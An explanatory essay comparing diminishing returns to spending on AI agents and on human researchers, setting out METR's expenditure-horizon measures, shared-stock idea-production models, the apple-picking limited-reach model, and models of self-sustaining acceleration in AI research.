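# Diminishing returns to AI spending and to human labour in research: the theories and the test that would separate them

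## What is being compared: a dollar of AI work and a dollar of human work

Research usually has diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar spent on a problem buys less progress than the one before. Economists have modelled this pattern in human research for decades. Research budgets can now also pay for AI agents, AI models that use tools to work on a problem over many steps without a person directing each one. Returns to spending on agents also diminish, but researchers disagree about why, and about whether they diminish faster than returns to human labour.

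A research manager with $10,000 to spend on making a program run faster could buy human labour or AI agent runs. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, assumes a wage of $150 an hour for a junior AI researcher, so the money would buy about 67 hours of work. AI companies charge for model use by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the November 2026 price of a leading model as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. At that price, $10,000 would buy 250 million written tokens if it paid for nothing else, but agents also need to read and run experiments. When METR let agents spend up to $10,000 each over five days on speeding up the training of a small language model, experiments made up roughly 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. On that split, the manager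 would have $1,000 to $3,000 left for the model, enough for at most 75 million written tokens.

### Expenditure, yield and returns

The comparison therefore depends on which costs are counted. From here on, expenditure means the total spent on wages, model use and experiment compute for a piece of research. Experiment compute is the computing used to run and test ideas, separate from that used to run the AI proposing them. METR's review of ways to measure agent ability also recommends counting all of these costs. If experiment compute is left out, a worker who tests hundreds of half-formed ideas appears to cost the same as one who thinks first and tests two.

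Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep learning at Nvidia, as saying of a single team that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees." He does not separate the cost of agents from the cost of experiments, but his remark suggests that managers already face this choice.

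Yield is the research progress that a given expenditure buys, such as a percentage speedup or a number of solved problems. The invented figures below compare an agent and a human researcher who start from the same program, and show the marginal return for each increase in budget.

| Expenditure | Agent's yield (speedup) | Agent's marginal return, points per extra $1,000 | Human yield (speedup) | Human marginal return, points per extra $1,000 |
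|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2.0% | 2.0 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| $2,000 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.5 |
| $5,000 | 2.9% | 0.13 | 2.4% | 0.43 |
| $10,000 | 3.0% | 0.02 | 4.2% | 0.36 |

At $1,000 the agent is more than three times as productive as the person. At $10,000 it is well behind.

The average return is yield divided by expenditure, and the marginal return is the extra yield from the next dollar. The two can favour different choices. At $5,000 the agent still has the higher average return, 0.58 points per $1,000 against the person's 0.48, but its last $3,000 bought less than a third of what the same money bought from the person. A manager who watches the average will keep paying for the agent too long. If the two sets of improvements simply added up, spending $5,000 on each would give a speedup of 5.3%, and spending $2,000 on the agent and $8,000 on the person would give about 6%, twice what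 the agent achieves alone. The combined speedup may be smaller, because the agent and the person may find some of the same improvements, and the theories disagree about how much they overlap.

Elasticity is the percentage rise in yield for a 1% rise in spending, or equivalently the marginal return divided by the average return. Between $5,000 and $10,000, the agent's elasticity is about 0.05 and the person's is about 0.8. Because elasticity has no units, it allows a rough comparison between a problem scored in seconds and one scored in theorems. It still depends on what one chooses to count, since going from 95% to 100% reliability increases successes only slightly but eliminates all failures.

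AI spending alone is also a poor measure of AI's contribution, because the value per dollar depends on elasticity. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, considers a firm that gets value V from expenditure E and chooses E to maximise V − E. The firm stops where the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value, so its marginal return is 1. Elasticity is the marginal return times E/V, so here it equals E/V. A firm whose agents have an elasticity of 0.2 therefore gets $5 of value for each dollar it spends on them, while an elasticity of 0.8 gives only $1.25. Steeply diminishing returns to agents would then go with a small agent budget and a large benefit from it. Cunningham thinks this is roughly the present situation, because agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to be unable to do it at all. That is a broad reading of the evidence, and no one has measured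 it across research as a whole.

### The equal-budget yield curve

The invented table is a coarse version of an equal-budget yield curve, which plots yield against expenditure for agents and for people who start from the same point with the same budget. METR's review labels the agent's line s_A(x) and the human's s_H(x), where x is expenditure. The expenditure horizon, in METR's terms, is the budget at which the human line overtakes the agent's.

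The lines are hard to draw because an agent's progress after the first $1,000 of a $10,000 run may differ from what it would have made with a total budget of $1,000. A person who expects to work for a week plans differently from one who expects to work for a day, and an agent may too. METR's review advises telling both the people and the agents their budget and how they will be scored, but says nobody knows how large the effect is. The review draws the agent's line bending more sharply than the human's because that seems to fit most tasks today, but says this could change.

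### Three shapes, and how the axes disguise them

Suppose three workers each achieve a 2% speedup with $1,000 and a 3% speedup with $2,000. With $16,000, they might reach 3.9%, 6% and 10.1% respectively.

The worker who reaches 3.9% is on a plateau, the part of a curve where more spending adds almost nothing. Each doubling of this worker's budget adds half as much as the previous one, and no budget can raise the total above 4%.

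The 6% worker has a log-linear curve, yield = a + b·log₂(x), on which each doubling of spending adds the same amount, here one percentage point. The curve has no ceiling, but an extra dollar at $10,000 of spending adds a tenth as much as one at $1,000, and each further point costs twice as much as the one before. Researchers often report curves of this kind when they test AI models with more computing power.

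Economists often describe human research with a power law, yield = c·x^ε, in which the elasticity ε is constant. Every doubling of x then multiplies the yield by the same factor. Here that factor is 1.5, so ε is about 0.58, and the figure for the last worker is 10.1%.

A log-linear curve is easy to mistake for a plateau on ordinary axes. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds one point, but going from $9,000 to $10,000 adds only 0.15, so the line looks nearly flat. On a logarithmic spending axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, the same curve becomes a straight line that seems to show steady progress. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that such a line means costs must grow exponentially to keep progress constant.

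The opposite mistake is to call a curve log-linear after seeing only its middle. No benchmark score can pass 100%, so its curve must level off eventually, but the stretch between about 20% and 80% often looks straight on a logarithmic cost axis. It is also hard to tell a log-linear curve from a power law over a short range. In the example, the two workers are at 4% and 4.5% after spending $4,000, a gap that noise could easily produce.

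METR's July 2026 post describes the newer agents' gains as roughly log-linear as spending rises into the thousands of dollars. Elsewhere, it describes agent progress as typically L-shaped, with a quick gain followed by a flat stretch. Both descriptions can fit the same set of runs. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, levelled off early after finding few or no improvements. The Decoder, a technology news site, cautions that results could differ for the newest generation of models.

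When both axes of a chart are logarithmic, the slope of a line is the elasticity. The philosopher Toby Ord used this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) to analyse a METR chart of how long a task an agent can complete at a given cost. Ord marks a "sweet spot" where the slope is 1 and a "saturation point" where it has fallen to 0.1, so that spending 10% more lengthens the tasks an agent can complete by only 1%. For Grok 4, the equivalent of an hour of human work cost 40 cents at the sweet spot and $13 at the start of its plateau. The human line stayed nearly straight at about $120 an hour, which was almost guaranteed because the chart measures a task's length by the time people take to do it.

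Ord also says that diminishing marginal returns set in at the sweet spot. Strictly, on a curve that steepens before it flattens, the marginal return starts to fall earlier. By the sweet spot it has fallen to the average return, and beyond that point the average falls too.

No test can use an unlimited budget, so any working definition of a plateau is a convention. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count growth as weak if, at the largest budget tested, a model gains less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. If the curve is still rising faster than that when the test stops, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* stresses. Whether a curve has flattened also depends heavily on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that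 raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on a set of hard mathematics problems, while going from 16 million to 30 million on a software benchmark added 0.3.

### Three reasons for yield to fall

If an agent's curve goes flat at $3,000, the agent may have run out of ability, in which case a better agent or a person would still find more. Another possibility is depletion, a fall in yield that occurs because someone has already made the easier discoveries, so anyone who took over would struggle too. Or the agent may still have good ideas but lack something else it needs, such as the computing power to test them.

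All of these explanations produce the same flat line, so watching it for longer will not show which is right. The manager might find out by handing the partly improved program to a person and seeing whether progress picks up, or by giving the same agent more compute for experiments. If neither helps, depletion becomes the more likely explanation, though one person's failure is weak evidence that no easy improvements are left.

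Some apparent plateaus come from how testers set up the agent. McFadyen and colleagues say that step limits, timeouts and poor handling of long records of earlier work can stop an agent from using a larger budget. These problems belong with the missing inputs, because a better harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions) would let performance rise with spending again.

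The causes can also operate together, and sometimes they cancel. Two prolific contributors to the contest behind METR's runs told METR that they had not become quicker at finding improvements with experience, because their tools and intuitions had got better but the remaining ideas had thinned out. Human yield can therefore hold steady even as ideas are depleted considerably. Ideas may also run out for one kind of worker but not another. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) treats any discovery an agent can make as easy for that agent, so an agent may use up its own supply and leave most of a person's supply untouched.

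The manager needs to know the cause because each has a different remedy. The first calls for a stronger agent or a person, the second for a different problem, and the third for more computing. The stakes are higher for AI companies because the research they give to agents includes work on making better AI. Cunningham and Shetty note that the standard economic models imply a lasting acceleration once AI takes part in that work. They argue that if each generation of agents can make only a limited set of discoveries, each new model will instead bring a single jump, after which progress will return to the pace that people set. Frequent releases could make those jumps look like smooth progress, so the overall record may not show which view is right. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models the outcome in any field as depending on the share of research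 tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how tight the remaining bottlenecks are.

There are four main accounts of why returns fall. On the shared-stock account, people and agents add to the same stock of ideas, and each addition makes the next one harder for both. On the limited-reach account, an agent can make only some of the remaining discoveries at any plausible level of spending, so its yield levels off while people continue to make progress. On the repeated-attempts account, extra money for agents mostly buys new attempts at the same problem, whereas people build on what they learned in earlier hours. On the scarce-inputs account, AI makes thinking cheap, and experiments, computing and time then limit how fast research moves.

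## Theory: one shared stock of ideas that gets harder to add to

The shared-stock account comes from the economics of growth. In a 1995 paper Charles Jones, a different economist from the Benjamin Jones mentioned earlier, treated everything researchers have found so far as a single quantity, A. Its growth rate depends on how much research is under way now and on how much people have already found:

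growth rate of A = θ × R^γ × A^(−β)

In studies of a whole economy, A is productivity. For the research manager's program, A could be its speed relative to the first version, so A = 2 means it runs twice as fast. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers working in a given year, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent γ allows for duplicated effort. If γ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If γ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them find the same things.

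The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling a program's speed halves the percentage rate at which the same effort improves it further. If β is 3, the rate falls to an eighth. If β is 0, past discoveries don't affect the rate.

### From yearly growth to total effort

A budget buys a total amount of effort, so it helps to turn the equation into one about totals. The growth rate of A is (1/A)(dA/dt). Multiplying both sides by A^β gives

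A^(β−1) × dA/dt = θR^γ

The left side is the rate at which A^β/β changes. Adding up both sides over time gives

A^β − A₀^β = βθS

Here A₀ is the starting level and S is total effort, with each year's research R counted as R^γ to allow for duplication. Once A is far above A₀, it is roughly proportional to S^(1/β).

Doubling total effort therefore multiplies A by 2^(1/β). With β = 1, A doubles. With β = 3, A rises by only 26%, and doubling it takes eight times the total effort.

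When β is below 1, doubling total effort more than doubles A. Ideas still get harder to find in Jones's sense, because the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement each year. So whether returns diminish can depend on whether one measures them in percentages or in absolute units.

### Two ways to add AI

Cunningham and Shetty sort most earlier models of AI research into two groups. In the first, AI multiplies the output of human researchers, so R = m × L, where L is the number of researchers and m is how many times faster AI makes them. If m is 2 and γ is 1, the growth rate doubles.

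In the second case, AI can do a researcher's whole job, and the cost of computing limits how many AI researchers a company can run. Then R = L + K/c, where K is the computing budget and c is the cost of an AI researcher as productive as a person. If a laboratory with 100 people spends $10 million a year on computing and each AI researcher costs $50,000 a year, R rises from 100 to 300.

Both versions change only R. The past enters the equation only through A, so it doesn't matter who made the earlier progress. Suppose a team of people and a team of agents separately double the speed of the same program. A is 2 in both cases, so whoever takes over, human or AI, should progress as fast on one team's program as on the other's.

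*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicitly. It combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one measure of R, and so can use the history of human research to estimate what AI research will do. How far labour and compute can replace each other within R is a separate dispute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports different results on this question from two versions of its model.

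### What long histories show

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence that β is large. They compared growth in American productivity, meaning the growth in output that increases in labour and capital cannot explain, with growth in research effort. They measured effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of college-educated men.

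From 1948 to 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year, rising nearly thirtyfold, while productivity grew by 1.41% a year, rising about two and a half times. If productivity growth had been steady, growth per researcher would have halved about every 14 years. Bloom and colleagues assumed γ = 1 and estimated β at about 3.1, so doubling total effort would raise productivity by about 25%.

Economists often summarise such results with the ratio r = γ/β, the return to research. When A and R grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of A divided by that of R. For the American economy, this gives 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies.

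Software seems to give higher returns. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied the open-source chess program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. They estimated β at 0.476 and γ at 0.392, which makes r about 0.83. At these values, doubling the rate of testing speeds up progress by 31%, and each doubling of the program's efficiency slows further progress by 28%. The number of tests is closer to a measure of experiment compute than of human labour, so the result may not apply to hours of thought.

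For each of four other fields, they had only one average rate of progress and the number of people publishing papers on the subject. They combined these with loose prior assumptions to get a range for r.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
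| SAT solvers (programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

These numbers are fragile. The two-year figure for SAT solvers, for example, combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with another paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. SAT solvers are the only case where the interval lies entirely above 1.

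### When research on AI feeds itself

When AI does the research and A is the efficiency of AI software, a rise in A also raises research effort. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by 1%. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(γs − β), so it increases as A increases if γs is greater than β, or equivalently if r × s is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds people or computers from outside. If s is 1, this happens when r is greater than 1.

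In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so s is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. With the Stockfish estimates, each later doubling takes about 6% longer than the last. With the median estimates for computer vision, the second doubling takes nine months, the third takes under seven, and infinitely many doublings would take about four years in total. This pattern would have to break down before then, but the example shows that a difference of a few tenths in r can determine whether progress slows down or speeds up.

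Eth and Davidson (2025) consider this case in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They compare the pace of software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and conclude that software has probably grown faster, which would put r above 1. They expect long training runs and limited computing power for experiments to slow an acceleration, but think AI researchers could plausibly work around both. Davidson and Houlden (2025) built a more detailed model of the same question in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Davidson and Houlden note that both studies draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

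*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several linked research sectors. Progress in one raises productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Because the loops reinforce each other, software research does not have to outweigh diminishing returns on its own. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, when growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years.

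Cunningham and colleagues tried to check whether current AI meets this condition. They set r at about 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to research both roughly tripled each year. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. From the relation between that score and training compute, they calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

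Anthropic's engineers reported that a model released in April 2026 made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so the increase is about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would put the true effect further below the threshold, but they also expect the effect per point to be rising.

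The threshold is uncertain. The same paper lists another estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year. With everything else in the formula unchanged, that estimate raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. A higher growth rate for research inputs would lower r and raise the threshold, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a July note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

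### What a single number leaves out

All of these predictions assume that A contains everything about past discoveries that matters for the next one. Cunningham and Shetty object that shallow progress and deep progress can produce the same A. One program might be 20% faster because someone tuned dozens of settings, and another because someone invented a better method. A is 1.2 for both, but the first program has few settings left to tune and the second has plenty. A worker who is good at tuning and bad at inventing would do much better on the second.

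Replacing the single number with even a slightly more detailed model can change the forecast. Cunningham and colleagues also model an algorithm with two parts, of which AI can improve only the second. Suppose each part takes 50 seconds. Making the second part ten times faster cuts the total from 100 seconds to 55. Making it ten times faster again saves only another 4.5 seconds. A self-sustaining acceleration can therefore turn into a brief spurt, even though ideas for improving the second part have not become harder to find.

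Defenders of the shared-stock account can reply that economists have fitted it to decades of research in many industries. The discoveries made in that time varied widely in depth, but an equation with few parameters still described their total. A richer model would need data on which discoveries remain to be made, and hardly anyone has that data.

That defence is weaker than it looks. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the American productivity data, they could not reject the hypothesis that measured research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13), partly because the two series rose so closely together. The evidence for Stockfish was stronger (p = 0.004), but they could not correct for developers running more tests when progress looked promising.

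The long histories also record only research by people, a limitation that better statistics would not remove. If people use up shallow and deep discoveries in fairly stable proportions, the level of A alone will be a good guide to what remains, but agents might use them up in different proportions. Cunningham and Shetty show that their model, which keeps shallow and deep discoveries separate, can produce exactly the same curve as Jones's when only people do the research. A good fit to human history therefore cannot show which model is right.

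### The curves this account predicts

If agents and people draw on the same stock, and agents duplicate work no more than people do, the two can differ only in how much effective research a dollar buys. If a dollar buys k times as much from agents as from people, then s_A(x) = s_H(kx), meaning that spending x on agents yields as much as spending kx on people. With k = 5, agents achieve for $2,000 what people achieve for $10,000, and for $20,000 what people achieve for $100,000. On a logarithmic spending axis, the agents' line is the human line shifted sideways by a constant distance. The lines never cross, so there is no expenditure horizon, and whichever worker is cheaper at $1,000 is still cheaper at $1 million.

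The invented figures in the previous section do not fit this pattern. There, a 2% speedup costs $1,000 with the agent and about $4,000 with a person, so k is 4. A 3% speedup costs $10,000 with the agent and about $6,700 with a person, so k is below 1.

The account also limits how sharply either curve can bend. The percentage improvement from an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total effort so far, whatever the value of β. If $1 million of human work has already gone into a problem, a person's tenth $1,000 should produce about 1% less improvement than the first. For agents with k = 5, the drop is about 4%. An agent that stopped making progress after $3,000 on such a problem would be hard to reconcile with a shared stock of ideas. This would be less surprising on a new problem, where $3,000 might be most of the total ever spent.

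## Theory: agents that can reach only some discoveries

Cunningham and Shetty built their apple-picking model to explain why, by spring 2026, agents were improving heavily optimised programs on their own but not replacing researchers. In March the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to work for two days on the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that together improved training time by 11%. Many of these were adjustments to settings, and Karpathy found agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas. The shared-stock account does not allow for a worker who is quick at one sort of discovery and hopeless at another. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, a robot picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person but cannot reach the top of the tree.

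### The equation and an example

Suppose a problem has a fixed set of equally valuable discoveries. People can find any of them, given enough time. An agent can find only a share λ, its reach, however much anyone spends on it. After spending x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of discoveries still unfound is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term is what remains within the agents' reach. People and agents both search there, so spending on either shrinks it. The second term is what remains beyond the agents' reach, and x_A does not appear in it because agents cannot make those discoveries. The constants r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find what remains. The exponentials come from assuming that every searcher looks at random, so each $1,000 turns up the same fraction of what is left.

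If λ = 0.2, r_H = 0.01 and r_A = 0.2 per $1,000, a person finds about 1% of all the remaining discoveries with each $1,000. An agent finds about 18% of the remaining discoveries it can reach, but it can reach only a fifth of all discoveries.

| Expenditure | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone | Found with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3.6% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| $5,000 | 12.6% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
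| $10,000 | 17.3% | 9.5% | 17.6% |
| $22,000 | 19.8% | 19.7% | 26.9% |
| $44,000 | 20.0% | 35.6% | 41.4% |

The agent makes more discoveries than people at first, but people catch up at about $22,000 of spending. The first $22,000 spent on the agent finds nearly 20% of the discoveries, but a second $22,000 adds only 0.24 percentage points, because almost nothing is left within its reach. A second $22,000 spent on people adds 15.8 points. So two agent runs make fewer discoveries than two people, even when one run makes as many as one person. Starting both runs at once doesn't help, since they would make mostly the same discoveries.

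### When to switch from agents to people

The best split follows from comparing what the next dollar buys. The marginal return to the agent is

λ r_A e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A)

and the marginal return to people is r_H times everything that remains:

r_H [λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)]

Setting the two equal and dividing both sides by e^(−r_H x_H) removes x_H altogether. Solving for x_A gives the switching threshold:

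x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

In the example this is 5 × ln(4.75), or about $7,800. A manager with less than that should spend it all on the agent. A manager with more should spend $7,800 on the agent and the rest on people, whether the rest is $1,000 or $1 million. Spending on the agent is worthwhile only if λr_A is greater than r_H, meaning that the first dollar spent on the agent yields more discoveries than the first dollar spent on people. In the example it yields four times as many.

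With $22,000, this split yields 26.9% of the discoveries, against just under 20% for either worker alone. The agent alone would find 15.8% with its $7,800, and the people alone would find 13.2% with their $14,200. The combined figure is about two points below the 29% sum because both would make some of the same discoveries.

### The expenditure horizon and the cost saving

The expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the agent still matches people, is about $22,000 in the example. METR notes that if the two curves have similar slopes where they meet, a small measurement error can change the horizon a lot.

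The horizon is not a spending target. A manager who gave the agent money until people caught up would spend $22,000 on it, nearly three times the best amount. A related measure, the cost saving, is the largest gap between what people would need to reach a given result and what the agent needs:

cost saving = the largest value of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x

Here s_H⁻¹ converts the agent's yield, s_A(x), into the human budget that would match it. The cost saving peaks at about $9,400 at the switching threshold, where people would need about $17,200 to find what the agent finds for $7,800. METR considers the cost saving closer to an agent's economic value but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

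The two measures respond to different kinds of progress in AI, and a long horizon is mostly a sign of reach. If the example's agent worked twice as fast for the same money, the horizon would rise only from $22,000 to $22,300, while the cost saving would rise by half, to about $14,100. If instead its reach doubled to 0.4, the horizon would rise to $51,000.

There is some evidence that newer models improve reach. METR cites McFadyen and colleagues, who found that gains between generations came mainly from reach and reliability rather than efficiency. It also cites Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), who tested agents on simulated cyberattacks and thought newer models had probably improved in both.

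The horizon also depends on who worked on the problem before. In this model, earlier agent work shortens it, but earlier human work leaves it unchanged because people deplete the discoveries inside and outside the agent's reach at the same rate. After $3,900 of agent spending, the horizon for further spending is about $9,000. At the $7,800 threshold it is zero, because from then on spending the next dollar on a person always yields at least as much as spending it on an agent. A matched-start comparison, which runs agents from equally good programs reached by people and by agents, would test for this difference.

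An agent can also end up further ahead if it starts from a program people have already improved. The example's agent leaves 80% of the discoveries unfound if it starts from nothing, no matter how long it runs. If it starts after people have spent $50,000, it can add at most 12 percentage points, but that leaves only 49% unfound. An agent can therefore set a new record on a well-studied problem even if it could never have matched the old record by itself.

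### Why each new model gives a single jump

Suppose the manager has spent $22,000 in the best way and a new model arrives with a reach of 0.3. It can make some discoveries that the old model could not, and people have already found 13% of those. The new model can add at most 8.7 points from the rest, plus 3.7 points from discoveries the old model could have made but didn't. After that it stalls too, and the manager goes back to paying people.

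Afterwards, people still find about 1% of whatever remains for each $1,000 of human work, because r_H does not depend on who made the earlier discoveries. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the remaining share falls along a straight line while people work, drops suddenly when the new agent is introduced, and then falls along a line parallel to the first. In absolute terms, people find a little less per dollar than they would have without the agent, because fewer discoveries remain.

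To match Jones's curve for human research, Cunningham and Shetty let the level of technology, A, depend on the share of discoveries found, a:

A = [ln(1/(1 − a))]^(1/β)

With only people at work, 1 − a equals e^(−r_H x_H), so A = (r_H x_H)^(1/β). That is Jones's curve, with a constant elasticity of 1/β. Adding agents changes the expression inside the brackets to

r_H x_H + ln[1/(1 − λ + λe^(−r_A x_A))]

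The agents' part cannot exceed ln(1/(1 − λ)), which is 0.223 in the example. People can contribute the same amount for $22,300, so no amount of agent work on this problem can be worth more than $22,300 of human work. If people had already put $1 million into the problem and β were 1, agents could raise A by at most 2.2%. The elasticity of agent spending falls towards zero as the agents' part approaches its limit.

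The model fits Jones only if the last few discoveries raise A far more than the early ones, because the set of discoveries is finite but A can grow forever. With β = 1, going from half to three quarters of the discoveries raises A by as much as the first half did. The picking part of the model doesn't require this assumption.

If λ is 1, agents can find everything, so the second term of the original equation disappears and a dollar of agent work counts for r_A/r_H times as much as a dollar of human work. The shared-stock account, with k = 20 in this example, is therefore a special case of the limited-reach account.

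### Agents that extend the reach of their successors

When the discoveries are about AI itself, making them can produce a better agent. In Cunningham and Shetty's self-improvement version, each step is one generation of models. A company runs each generation until it has made every discovery within its reach, while people find a constant fraction of the remainder. Once total discoveries a pass a minimum ā, needed before any useful agent exists, the reach of the next generation is

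next λ = β(a − ā)

Here β measures how much reach each extra discovery adds, so a higher value speeds up progress. It is a different parameter from the β in Jones's function, where a higher value slows progress down.

Let f(λ) be the density of discoveries right at the edge of the agent's reach. If reach grows by a small amount Δ, agents make f(λ)Δ more discoveries, and these extend the next generation's reach by f(λ)βΔ. Progress sustains itself without further human work if each extension is larger than the one before:

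f(λ)β > 1

When discoveries are evenly spread, f is 1. With β = 1.5, two extra points of reach lead to three more, then 4.5, and so on. With β = 0.8, the same two points lead to 1.6 more, then 1.28, and the gains total only 10 points, including the first two.

Strictly, the formula holds only if people have found none of the discoveries just beyond the agent's reach. If they have found a share h of them, a better agent has fewer new ones to make, and the condition becomes (1 − h)f(λ)β > 1. If they have found half, β must be twice as large to meet the condition.

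The density f can vary along the tree, so an acceleration can start where discoveries are dense and die out where they are sparse. In the shared-stock account, by contrast, the condition r × s > 1 always holds or never holds if r and s are constant. In the tree model, an acceleration can begin well before agents match people at everything, or fail to begin even after they do. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that fully automating AI research is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

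Nobody has measured f for AI research. Cunningham and Shetty guess that discoveries within reach are plentiful in prompting and harness design, where testing an idea takes few resources. They think such discoveries are scarcer in pre-training, the long first stage of training a model, because learning whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of resources. They call this version a proof of concept. It also assumes that β stays constant. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that loss and repetition grow as a company puts more agents on a problem, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

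### How well the assumptions hold

The model predicts a true plateau, and the roughly log-linear gains of the newer agents in METR's runs are weaker evidence against it than they seem. In the worked example, the three doublings between $2,000 and $16,000 add 4.4, 4.9 and 3.2 points, which could look log-linear on a noisy chart. The plateau becomes obvious only at the next doubling, which adds 0.8 points.

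Discoveries may also get gradually harder for an agent. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) describes panels of AI judges looking for issues in the same tasks. Each judge added 4.7 findings on average in panels of up to four, and 2.0 as panels grew from 16 to 32. Small panels caught the critical issues, but only large ones found the corner cases. Finding faults is easier than inventing methods, so the limit on what an agent can discover may be sharper in research. But even if the agent in the example could find the other 80% of discoveries at only a hundredth of its usual rate, its second $22,000 would add about 3.5 points instead of 0.24. Spending that money on people would still add much more.

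Which discoveries an agent can reach depends on its harness as well as its model. *AgentDiscover* (2026) compared agents that plan their own search with systems in which a person fixes the search method beforehand. The agents got better scores at lower cost, and clearing their working memory from time to time made them more likely to escape a stall. An estimate of λ based on a plateau measured with a poor harness would therefore be too low.

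Which discoveries agents can reach also depends on the problem. The *AgentDiscover* method works only where a program can score each attempt automatically. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes agents at AI companies completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to verify. A value of λ from one problem may be a poor guide to its value for another.

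The model also assumes that people can find everything an agent can. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, 41% of the human participants said the AI had found issues they missed, while 19% had found issues the AI missed. Most were novices, and experts with more time might have caught more. But if agents can make some discoveries that people would never make at any plausible cost, the human curve has a ceiling too, which weakens the case for switching to people and staying with them.

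**Undirected search.** Real researchers choose where to look. If the people in the example searched only the 80% that the agent had not, they would find about 13 points for their $14,200 instead of 11. That supports Cunningham and Shetty's view that directed search might not change the main results much, at least for human researchers.

Direction may matter more for agents. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tested whether agents could rediscover the findings of published papers, and found that they favoured easier questions and struggled to build on earlier discoveries. In one task about memory, they often worked on raising a performance score, which gave clear feedback, and so recovered fewer of the published paper's findings about the underlying mechanism. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents hundreds of hours of computing on two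 research questions. The agents produced minor findings of interest but answered neither question, and they settled on unpromising approaches too early. Some of the apparent limits on what agents can discover may therefore come from poor choices of direction, which a person could correct with little effort.

Cunningham and Shetty regard apple-picking as a simplified version of searching a bumpy landscape. They conjecture that agents are good at climbing nearby hills and worse at finding distant ones. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, argues that if the landscape is random, so that researchers can't use one result to predict the next, AI would not help at all and progress would depend on how many ideas people can test. People could reach no further than agents on such a landscape, so a limit like λ makes sense only if problems have a structure that people can see and agents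 miss.

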